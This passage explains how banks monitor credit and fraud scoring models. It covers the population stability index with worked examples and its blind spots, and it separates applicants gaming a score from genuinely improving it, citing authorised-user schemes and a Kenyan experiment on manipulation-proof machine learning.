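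If applicants can leave a field blank, a blank must not give a better score than an honest but unfavourable answer. Otherwise people with large debts will learn not to mention them. Treating every blank as the worst answer would be unfair to people who don't have the information, so the bank should ask for it before deciding.

### Measuring drift

Lenders often monitor drift, or gradual distribution shift, with the *population stability index* (PSI). It compares the share of people in each score band when the bank developed the model with the share now:

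> PSI = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

With four bands, the calculation might look like this:

| Score | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| 500–599 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 600–699 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 × ln(0.833) = 0.009 |
| 700 or more | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × ln(0.75) = 0.014 |
| **Total** | | | **0.064** |

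By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 means a major shift. This bank's PSI therefore counts as little change, even though the share of applicants in the lowest band has grown by half.

The rule also ignores sample size. With no drift at all, the average PSI is roughly:

> (number of bands − 1) × (1/people then + 1/people now)

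With ten bands, 10,000 people in the earlier sample and 100 applicants this week, the index averages 0.091 by chance alone, so it will often exceed 0.1. With 10,000 applicants this week, the average falls to 0.0018. A bank should set its limit according to the number of people it compares.

A low population stability index (PSI) doesn't show that a fraud model is safe from attack. Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The model normally puts 900 of these in its highest-risk band, which contains 10,000 payments. If thieves find a way to move all 900 into the lowest-risk band, which contains 900,000, the model misses them, but the PSI is still less than 0.0001.

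The PSI can also miss a change in what a score means. In 2020, US law required lenders to report many borrowers with payment holidays as up to date. The average score on FICO, the most widely used US credit score, rose from 703 in 2019 to 710 in 2020, although unemployment had briefly passed 14 per cent. A bank therefore needs limits on actual default rates as well, even though those figures arrive later.

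### Gaming a score or earning it

A car's detector should give the same answer when someone puts stickers on a stop sign. A credit model can't simply ignore the changes applicants make, because some applicants become more likely to repay. Paying off a credit card is a valid reason for a better score, unlike inventing a salary.

The difficult cases involve true information that doesn't reflect lower risk. In the United States, people have paid strangers to add them as authorised users of a credit card with a good payment history. The card then appears on the buyer's credit record, and the buyer's score can rise even though they are no more reliable. In 2007 FICO planned to ignore all authorised-user accounts, but this would also have hurt people who shared a card with a spouse. It kept counting the accounts and tried to detect the paid-for ones instead.

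A requirement can separate these cases by whether a change affects the probability of repayment. The score should respond to changes that do, such as paying off debt, and as little as possible to changes that don't. This corresponds to the distinction between sensitivity and stability for neural networks, but the bank needs evidence about cause and effect to decide which changes affect repayment. A correlation in past data isn't enough, because it may disappear once people learn which changes raise their score.

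*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that tested a way to account for this. The researchers paid people according to rules based on how they used their smartphones, which gave them a reason to change their behaviour. They estimated how hard each behaviour was to manipulate and designed rules that allowed for this. When participants knew the rules, these rules performed better than those produced by ordinary machine learning. A bank that has to explain its decisions to applicants could use the same approach, but it would first have to measure which behaviours its own customers can change and how easily.
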